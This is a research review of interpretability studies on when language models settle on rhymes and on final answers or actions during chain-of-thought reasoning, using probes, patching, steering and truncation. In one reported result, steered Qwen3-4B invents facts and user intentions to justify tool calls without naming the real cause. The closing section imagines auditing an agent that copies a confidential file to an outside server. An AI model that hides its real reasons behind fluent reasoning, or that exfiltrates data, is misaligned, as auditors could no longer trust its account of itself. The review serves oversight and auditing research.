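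## Where a model settles on a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test for latent planning because the first line fixes the sound the second has to end on. A model could choose its rhyme word in advance and write a line that leads up to it, or it could write most of the line freely and look back for a rhyme just before the end. The finished couplet doesn't show which happened, so researchers have used probes, attention weights and interventions to find the token and layer at which a model settles on its rhyme. They disagree about how many models plan the rhyme in advance.

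### The finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers analysed it with a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder in which one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

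*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the researchers changed these features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added features for "green", the model ended its line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme, removing the comparison with a starving animal. The features therefore meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

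The evidence comes from a small number of poems. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) cites a 70% success rate for the interventions across 25 poems, and notes that Lindsey and others found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. The interventions had an effect only at the newline token. However, Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and others did not analyse the hidden states at the last word of the first line, where the rhyme sound enters the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Later studies used models whose weights are public.

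### What probes find at the newline

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University examined 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let it write the second, for example "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

For the probes, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets. They then removed the second line of each couplet and had each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe had to predict the last word of the model's line from the hidden state at one layer and token. On average, that word came eight tokens after the newline.

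To check whether probes can predict a word eight tokens ahead in any text, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline probes for couplets did far better at about the same distance.

The comparison with The Pile can't rule out a simpler explanation. If the newline's hidden state contains the word "fright", a probe can learn to predict "night" from it, whether or not the model uses that state to choose "night". The comparison misses this because ordinary text usually has no earlier word that predicts a later one in this way. Ma and Rui acknowledge that their probe may be working like this.

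Probe accuracy was high at the last word of the first line and at the newline, and lower once the model had started on the second line. Ma and Rui measured the gap in accuracy between the newline and the first token after it, at whichever layer the gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. An auditor with only these probe results might conclude that the larger models in all three families plan rhymes at the newline.

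### Patching and the handoff in Gemma-3-27B

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Both prompts in a pair start the second line the same way, in this case with "and hoped that". While a model processed the "fright" prompt, they replaced its hidden state at one token with the state from the "fear" run, then counted how often the finished line rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". They sampled 20 completions per pair, or 100 for each condition.

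The table gives the share of lines that took on the other prompt's rhyme when they patched one token at all layers at once.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the newline changed at most 7% of the rhymes. The newline mattered only in Gemma-3-27B, although probes could also decode the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Gemma-3-12B also had a positive probe gap, but patching its newline changed no rhymes.

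Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that influence over the rhyme shifts from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. Patches to the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of their effect at about that depth, where patches to the newline became effective. The newline patches peaked at layer 33, where they changed the rhyme in 63% of lines. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the rate varied between 40% and 90% across only five prompt pairs. Steering vectors, which Ma and Rui calculated from many more prompts, showed the same shift in the three largest models. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines between layers 30 and 40.

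Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. In the early layers, the rhyme information that affects the second line is at the last word, and changing it there also changes what later layers copy. Around layers 28 to 30, attention heads copy the information into the hidden state at the newline. Patching the last word above those layers is too late to alter the copy. Patching the newline below them has little effect, because the heads then add the original rhyme from the unpatched last word. Above layer 30, the tokens of the second line get the rhyme mainly from the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the newline also holds rhyme information, but the later tokens take it directly from the last word.

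These experiments test only one of the two conditions for latent planning. They show that the newline's hidden state in Gemma-3-27B affects the rhyme several tokens later. Ma and Rui did not measure whether that state also affects the words in between, and their prompts already fixed the first two or three of those words.

### From attention weights to five heads

Ma and Rui next searched for the heads that copy the rhyme to the newline. They first patched each head in layers 27 to 45 individually, replacing its output at the newline with its output from the run with the other rhyme. No single head had a measurable effect. These layers contain more than 500 heads, too many to test in every combination, so Ma and Rui used attention weights to decide which ones to patch together.

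The heads were ranked by the weight each gives to the last word of the first line when it gathers information for the newline. Three heads attend almost exclusively to that word: head 4 in layer 30 (a weight of about 0.99) and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 (0.97 and 0.95). A second group, in layers 28 to 36, gives it weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

Patching the top three heads together still changed almost no rhymes. Patching the top five changed 46%, nearly three quarters of the share changed by replacing the whole hidden state at layer 33. The two additional heads, head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28, give the rhyme word much less weight than the first three do.

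The five heads may carry overlapping information, so that the original rhyme survives until a patch replaces most of it. Alternatively, the fourth and fifth heads may account for most of the effect, because a head's influence also depends on the value vectors it passes on. Patching those two alone would help decide between these explanations, but Ma and Rui report only control sets and sets that start from the top of the ranking. Their outcome measure may also make the jump look more abrupt than it is. They counted lines that ended in the other rhyme, and a patch could make that rhyme many times more likely but still too rare to appear in 100 samples.

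A stricter version, called path patching, isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the newline. Ma and Rui first ran the original prompt with only the hidden state at the last word replaced, and recorded what each head produced at the newline. Then they ran the unaltered prompt and inserted the recorded outputs of the selected heads. The top five heads now changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, or 90% of the rate for the whole hidden state. With so few prompt pairs, the difference between 46% and 57% could be due to chance. Adding more heads did not help, and with 15 heads the rate dropped to 32%. The extra heads may have brought in other information that conflicted with the new rhyme.

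Ma and Rui tested heads with low attention weights, but their tests could easily have missed heads that affect the rhyme. Patching heads one at a time did not reveal even the five that later worked as a group, so it gives little evidence about the others. Patching random sets of heads never changed the rhyme, and neither did a control based on the comma. But if two low-attention heads have an effect only when both are patched, a random set of five from these layers would include both less than once in 15,000 draws. A more direct test would be to patch all the heads outside the top five at once, which Ma and Rui do not report. Their search also left out heads below layer 27.

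The experiment therefore supports the claim that these five heads are enough to redirect most of the rhymes that patching the newline can redirect. Other heads may also carry the rhyme, and the model may not need these five, because Ma and Rui inserted outputs from another run but did not remove the heads from an ordinary run. The experiment also does not show whether the model normally reads the rhyme at the newline or responds to it only when a patch puts it there.

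### Steering in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler intervention on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they collected 105 first lines, averaged the model's hidden states over 85 of them, and kept the other 20 for testing. The steering vector was the difference between two rhyme families' averages. They added 1.5 times this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model write the second line.

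Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes did without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The result for Gemma-3-27B agrees with Ma and Rui's, even though the two teams used different prompts.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. They gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and had it supply the missing word. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model should find a word with the right sound more often than chance. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. In one example, steering Gemma-2-9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing"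 to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, much of this effect came from two attention heads. After a first line ending in "brick", the unsteered model favored "every trick" as the ending of its second line, while the steered model favored "sun and rain". Copying only the two heads' outputs from the steered run into the unsteered run produced 89% of that change in preference. Across four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%.

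Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the first line's last word and the newline, but they substantially affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. Their attention maps therefore don't show where in the line the rhyme makes a difference.

Finally, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to particular tokens in Gemma-3-27B. When they blocked both the last word and the newline, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and planned well, though its lines led to the rhyme most reliably when both were available. So patching the newline can redirect most rhymes, yet the model can largely do without it, apparently because the last word serves as a second source. This kind of compensation makes ablation results hard to interpret.

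### Late rhymes in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when they tested couplets in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They took 985 first lines on 43 topics and used transcoders to trace how a model arrives at its rhyme word. In the larger models, features that signal that a line is about to end become active late in the second line. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed". The sound features then help produce a word like "laid".

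Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the sound features at the end of the first line amount to a plan by suppressing them and amplifying the features of a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The features therefore cause the later rhyme, which meets the first condition for latent planning.

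For the second condition, they compared lines written with and without this steering. They removed the last word of each line and had the steered model supply another. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changes steering had made to the middle of the line didn't make the new rhyme any more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active in the largest model before it wrote "in the night". When they activated features of this kind while the models continued simple stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. Planning increased with scale, as it had for "an accountant", but it extended over a few words, not a whole line.

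### Gemma-2-2B and the six failed methods

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They analysed the model with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, and set two requirements for a planning feature. The feature must promote a specific later word, and suppressing it at an earlier token must remove that word from the output and change both the next word and at least one word in between.

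No feature met both requirements. Features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last step. At that step, the model combined features for speech sounds with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvises the rhyme.

The same procedure did find planning in Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks. One task was to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which requires a "1" later in the code. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens before it was due. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and never wrote the part that contains the "1". This is a positive control for plans in code but not for planned rhymes. Nainani and colleagues also report only one couplet in detail.

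Jacopin, in a preprint he wrote alone, originally reported the opposite. He argued that Gemma-2-2B did plan its rhymes, but that six methods that work on the residual stream had failed to detect this and only a cross-layer transcoder revealed it. His prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme word, for instance after "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when he added the feature at the last token, but stayed near 0.00000005 when he added it at any other.

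In July 2026 he published a corrected version. The token he had called the planning site is the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the rhyme word. He now calls it a "commitment site", because further experiments showed that the same intervention has no causal effect at the newline. A feature added at the last token cannot shape the words leading up to the rhyme, because the model writes the rhyme word next. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires an effect more than one token later, so this is not planning. The corrected result is compatible with the conclusion that Gemma-2-2B improvises.

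The failure of the other six methods is also less informative than it first appears. Four of them also injected transcoder features, selected in other ways, according to Jacopin's appendix. For all six, he counted a success only if the intended word became the model's top choice, but in the later experiment he measured how much the word's probability rose. The six methods also added a signal for the new rhyme without suppressing the old one. Jacopin gives both differences as reasons for the failures. On one prompt, adding without suppressing changed the attention pattern only about a thirteenth as much as doing both. Even the successful method rarely had a large effect. It raised the new word's probability to 0.1 or more in 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme, and in 98 the probability stayed below one in a million.

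Jacopin ran a positive control in which one of the failed methods, a steering vector, changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. This shows that the method can redirect a factual answer. But Maar and colleagues redirected rhymes in all 23 of their models with a similar kind of vector. They added it at the end of the first line, while Jacopin added his at the final token. The position of the intervention may therefore matter as much as the method.

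Jacopin also identified attention heads that he believes carry the choice of rhyme, but he defined them by how much their attention weights changed during the intervention. The largest change was a drop from 0.316 to 0.270. This shows that the intervention affected the head, which is weaker evidence than Ma and Rui's patching, which showed that their five heads affect the rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a more direct test of the newline in open models, using patching without a transcoder. The prompts were pairs of poems whose third lines had different rhymes, and the patch replaced the entire hidden state at the newline after that line, at every layer. The fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. The newline states within a pair differed, so the newline encodes which word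 ended the third line, but this had almost no effect on the rhyme six words later. The models rhymed correctly in only about 30% of lines, which limits how many rhymes any patch could have redirected, but the 11 cases are still less than 1% of the total.

### How method and definition shape the answer

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study requires before it calls something planning.

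| Study | Models | Where it intervenes | What it looks for | Result for couplets or poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, three families | Last word and newline | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, several families | Last word and newline | Steering changes the rhyme, and earlier words lead up to it | All 23 models |
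| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | Steering makes earlier words favour the new rhyme | Little planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Tokens before the rhyme word | A feature for one specific word shapes the line | No planning |
| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | Each token in turn | The effect is concentrated at one token | Choice at the final token |

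The most important difference is in how the two papers interpret steering at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues count its success as evidence that the model represents a planned rhyme, while Ma and Rui think it shows that the model uses the first line's rhyme word as it writes. Changing the hidden state at "fright" to resemble "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt. This would also affect a model that looked back for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, so steering at the last word of the first line cannot distinguish planning from improvisation. Maar and colleagues' better evidence for planning is the test in which models restore a missing rhyme from the rest of the line.

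That test's result seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's, since both teams studied Qwen3 models. But a line can pass the test if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the model retrieves the sound near the end and sometimes plans a short phrase. They also kept steering the model while it filled the gap, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after either version of the line. That would hide a modest amount of preparation.

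Nainani and colleagues searched for a specific word, while the patching and steering experiments looked for changes in the rhyme sound. Suppose a model fixes the sound "-abit" at the newline but chooses between "habit" and "rabbit" only at the end. The model could have a planning site by Ma and Rui's standard but be improvising by Nainani and colleagues' standard.

Their tools could also have missed a site like the one in Gemma-3-27B, because their features came from MLP outputs. When Ma and Rui replaced MLP outputs at the newline, the rhyme never changed, and only the attention heads had an effect. However, Jacopin's later experiments suggest that Gemma-2-2B has no similar site.

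Some of the variation must still come from the models, because Ma and Rui applied the same method and definition to all 14 and found a clear effect in only one. Size alone does not explain it, because Llama-3.1-70B shows no effect at the newline, while Maar and colleagues found a pronounced one in the much smaller Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui do not know whether Gemma-3-27B's architecture or its training is responsible.

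## When a reasoning model settles on its answer

In a rhyming couplet, about eight tokens separate the newline from the rhyme, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a question or takes an action. Auditors often look for the model's intentions in this text, called a chain of thought. The text is most informative if the model makes its choice while writing, because text written after the choice may only justify it.

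Researchers have three main ways to study when a model settles on its answer. They can train a probe to predict the final answer from a hidden state partway through the reasoning. They can cut the reasoning short, make the model answer immediately, and compare that answer with the one it gives after its full reasoning. Or they can alter the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

The three measures can place the same choice at different points in the reasoning. Suppose a model writes 40 sentences and then answers "C". A probe might predict "C" after sentence 2, while the model might not consistently answer "C" when interrupted until sentence 20. Changing its hidden state at sentence 30 might still switch the answer to "B". Commitment is the point after which the answer will not change unless something alters the model's state, and each measure captures only part of that.

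### Tool calls decoded before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice between calling an external tool, such as a weather service, and responding without one. Their main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The prompts came from the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. They combined a user's request with descriptions of the available tools, which did not always suit the request.

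They trained linear probes to predict what each model would do. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 95% in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 90% in the fourth. AUROC fell early in the reasoning, then rose to almost 100% by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases and differed in the rest.

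To test whether this information affects the choice, they computed the difference between the average hidden states before tool calls and before other responses. They then steered the models by adding this difference to induce tool calls or subtracting it to suppress them. Steering reversed the model's choice in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the rates at the strongest setting, each based on 100 prompts.

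| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

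In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted that the tool only adjusted volume, reasoned that this might be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on the category for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of these Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. A model can therefore justify a choice fluently in its chain of thought without mentioning what caused it.

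Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode an action before they begin to deliberate in text. The probe results alone don't establish this, because a request and a list of tools often make the right choice fairly obvious. A probe could predict the model's behaviour by detecting that no tool fits the request, even if the model had not yet chosen. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text would show how much this matters, but their method description doesn't include one.

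The steering results show that the direction influences the choice, but not that it does so before the reasoning. The vector came from hidden states before the first reasoning token, but the researchers added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout the text it then generated, so it could have affected the choice by changing the reasoning. The results for Qwen3-4B suggest this, since steering at full strength reversed more choices with reasoning on than with it off. If the model had fixed its choice before reasoning, there would be no obvious reason for this difference.

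### Cutting the reasoning short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located commitment by truncation. They split a chain of thought into n sentences and made n + 1 versions of it, containing the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all n sentences. At the end of each version they closed the reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which made the model answer at once. They recorded the answer and the model's confidence pᵢ, based on the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

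i* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Suppose confidence is 0.10 without any reasoning and 0.12, 0.15, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of five sentences. The largest rise, 0.65, comes at the third sentence, so the boundary is there. They also set a threshold halfway between the first and last values, here 0.50. They say the model has no guess when confidence is below the threshold. When confidence is above it, they count the model's answer as a final guess if it matches the one it gives after full reasoning, and as a temporary guess otherwise.

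They applied this to three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 mathematics set, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the change. The boundary often came after only 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4-26B, but after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, the models sometimes held a temporary guess with high confidence and then dropped it. A confident answer at one truncation point is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless the answers at later points match.

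After the boundary, the models often kept checking their work. Sentences starting with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so an auditor would struggle to locate it by reading the text. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the final answer.

They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In one condition, they kept the whole text and altered only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 95% of runs with changes after the boundary and 61% with changes before it. When they altered 50%, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively.

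Numbers before the boundary clearly matter more, although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because a model given only the first part has no later text to help it recover. But changing half of the later numbers also changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the earlier text was intact and had been enough to produce the original answer. The later steps usually don't change the answer when reasoning proceeds normally, but errors in them still can.

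The boundary also can't show how often models decide before they reason, because Scalena and colleagues' selection removed many of the cases in which the model might have known its answer from the start. They wanted problems where reasoning helps, so they dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every case in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

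### Predicting the boundary with a probe

Truncation is slow because the model has to answer again after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or a final guess. The probe used learned weights to combine the hidden states from the end of each recent sentence. It "fired" when it predicted a final guess at two sentences in a row. They trained it on MATH-500 and tested it on separate problems from that set and on three other datasets.

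| Model | Fired too early, MATH-500 | Never fired, MATH-500 | Fired too early, other sets | Never fired, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 3–20% | 0% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 25% | 0% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 0–21% | 0–2% |

For gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, an appendix gives 5% and 0% instead, so the error rates for that model are uncertain. In every setting, the probe fired exactly at the boundary in 27% of traces or fewer. On some datasets, an auditor who relied on the probe would place the model's commitment to an answer too early in one trace out of five.

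The probe is useful for saving computation. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b the first time the probe predicted a final guess saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and preserved 89% of the accuracy. But the probe doesn't independently confirm that the boundary marks a decision, because its training labels came from the truncation test.

### Early answers that do not last

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used truncation on problems that models can often solve without reasoning, the kind that Scalena and colleagues excluded. He compared versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from three successive training stages on sums of four- and six-digit numbers. Each version wrote out its reasoning for 77 problems. Dalton cut the text after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step and asked all three versions for the answer.

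The models often answered correctly before any reasoning. Their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only towards the end. An auditor who looked for the first correct answer would often place the decision before the reasoning began.

Dalton defines commitment more strictly, as the earliest point from which every later forced answer is correct. In every combination of writer and reader, at most 18.8% of runs had reached that point halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% had reached it 80% of the way through. By the end, the share was between 40.0% and 84.4%, depending on the combination.

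The model may still encode the answer during the drop in the middle. If it is interrupted at "the tens digit is 7", it may give a partial result even if its hidden state still contains what it needs for the full sum. The definition also counts only correct answers, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer never counts as committed.

Another of Dalton's experiments gives clearer evidence that reasoning can overturn an early answer. The earliest and final versions of the model both answered ten problems correctly without reasoning, but the earliest version had also written reasoning for each that led to a wrong answer. When Dalton supplied all of that faulty reasoning, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the final version gave it on seven.

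Dalton concludes that being able to decode an answer from a model does not mean the model has committed to it. His probes support this only indirectly. At the end of the prompt, they detected carries, the digits passed from one column of a sum to the next, with roughly 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. But the probes for digits of the final answer did slightly worse than always choosing the most common digit. Dalton showed that carries can be decoded and that a model can give an answer early without keeping it, but he did not decode the final answer early and then observe the model abandon it.

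### The next word as a rival explanation

A probe that predicts the final answer partway through the reasoning may be detecting something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model names options as it compares them. Just before it names one, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. If that option is also the final answer, a probe can succeed by detecting the next word.

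They first showed how much a probe's accuracy can depend on its distance from the written answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved artificial puzzles with several possible answers, writing out its reasoning before answering. The probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the model's conclusion, about as often as guessing would. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

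To distinguish between the two explanations, they trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states. Suppose the possible answers are Amber, Birch and Cedar, the final answer is Cedar, and the model is about to write "Birch" in "The second rule excludes Birch". At the token before "Birch", one probe predicts the next name, Birch, and the other predicts the final answer, Cedar. A probe that detects a decision should do well on Cedar, while one that detects the coming word should do well on Birch.

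The main test used 353 puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B had solved correctly. In each, the hidden state came from just before the model first named a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one. The first probe predicted the next name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance, and the second predicted the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. Chance was higher for the first probe because the next name was always a wrong option, so a probe could improve its odds just by learning to avoid the right one.

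Han and colleagues summarise the difference as the emission gap, which compares how far each probe exceeds chance:

gap = (accuracy on next name − its chance level) − (accuracy on final answer − its chance level)

The gap here is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.575 on the same kind of puzzle. Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.511 on logic problems from a public benchmark, but some of the hidden states came after the model had named the right answer. Only 61 problems met the stricter condition, too few for the planned test.

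A weak result on the final answer could also mean that the probe was bad at detecting answers. Han and colleagues checked this by adding the vector for the correct option's name to each hidden state and retraining the probe. With the vector at full strength, the probe identified the answer 97.5% of the time. At a tenth of that strength its accuracy was 31.7%, and at a thirtieth it was 24.9%, still above the 22.1% with nothing added. This positive control shows that the probe could detect a fairly faint signal of this form. The model might represent its eventual answer in another form, which this control does not test. On the public logic problems, the probe could not detect the signal even at a tenth of full strength, so the control supports only the puzzle results.

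In an exploratory test, they also replaced the hidden state just before one option's name with the state from just before another option's name in the same text. The model wrote the other name next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is unsurprising, since a hidden state just before a name has to help produce that name. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as without any replacement (0.3%), so what the model writes next can change without changing its final answer. Their attempt to steer the final answer failed its preliminary check, changing none of 400 answers, and they drew no conclusion from it.

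These results weaken the case for using probes in the middle of reasoning to detect early decisions. They are less of a problem for the tool-call probes, which used hidden states from before the reasoning started, usually hundreds of tokens before the model called a tool.

### When the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and used a probe that could draw on every hidden state up to the current position. They tested the probe wherever the next option letter in the reasoning differed from the letter the model finally chose. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline by 23.0 percentage points for the next letter and 62.8 points for the final answer.

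In passages before the model had referred to any option letter, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was still 40.2 points above the baseline, so it was not simply copying the answer from the text. It also followed the model's choice rather than the truth. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's final answer before the model writes it.

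The difference between 62.8 and 23.0 points does not measure how much information the model holds about each target. The final answer stays the same throughout a text, so the probe only needs to identify one letter per question, whereas the next letter keeps changing. The puzzles and MMLU also differed in the task, the probe and the positions tested. Han and colleagues tried to run both tasks under the same conditions, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles, so nobody yet knows what reverses the pattern. They treat the unreliable training as a failed measurement, not as evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

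The two-target test matters more to an auditor than either result. If a probe predicts an answer in the middle of reasoning, the auditor should also test it against the rival target at the same position. If the probe still predicts the final answer when the model is about to name something else, the auditor can rule out that it only detects the next word. That would show that information about the answer is present, but not that the model has stopped considering alternatives.

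### A decision that forms late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a choice that is harder to predict from the prompt. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's hidden state predicted the decision with an AUROC of 66.4%. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 63.1%, so the hidden state added little. The probe's AUROC was still between 64% and 68% three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and rose to 97.6% at the end.

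The same method found an early decision in a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to decide without reasoning. The probe's AUROC at the end of the prompt was 99.7%, compared with 62.1% for the words alone. The low result for the reasoning model therefore probably does not mean that the probes cannot detect such decisions. That result does depend on the prompts, which were short reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the hidden state before reasoning contained a modest signal beyond the text, though much weaker than the signal after reasoning.

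They also controlled for differences between conversation types. Cases where the model should speak came from a different source than many of the cases where it should stay silent, so a probe trained on the mixture could appear to detect a decision when it was only detecting the source. The early signal fell close to the text baseline when they compared cases within one type. The early tool-call signal might shrink under a similar comparison.

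The jump at the end is harder to interpret because, by then, the model has written its reasoning and is about to write its decision. The probe may be detecting a conclusion already stated in the text or, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles, the next word. The main evidence for a late decision is the probe's poor performance earlier, and all the evidence comes from only four positions in the reasoning and 196 examples.

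*Why2Speak* also shows how truncation can mislead. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Disrupting the usual format pushed the model back towards speaking almost every time, so a changed decision doesn't by itself show that the missing content mattered. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content had a modest effect.

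This problem is worse when the model has few answers to choose from. An interrupted model is unlikely to match its final answer to an open mathematics problem by accident, so a match is fairly strong evidence that the text so far was enough to reach that answer. But if there are only two options and the model always defaults to "speak" when interrupted, it will match every case in which it would eventually have spoken. An auditor could mistake that default for an early commitment.

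### Dating a choice in an audit

Suppose an agent writes 40 sentences of reasoning and then copies a confidential file to an outside server. The auditor wants to know whether the agent decided to copy the file before it started reasoning.

If a probe predicts the copying before sentence 1 and clearly does better than a classifier that sees only the prompt, the auditor can say that the hidden state already contained information about what the agent would do, but not that the agent had chosen. The information could reflect a tendency that the reasoning might still have reversed. If the probe finds nothing, the choice may have formed later, or the probe may have missed information that was already there.

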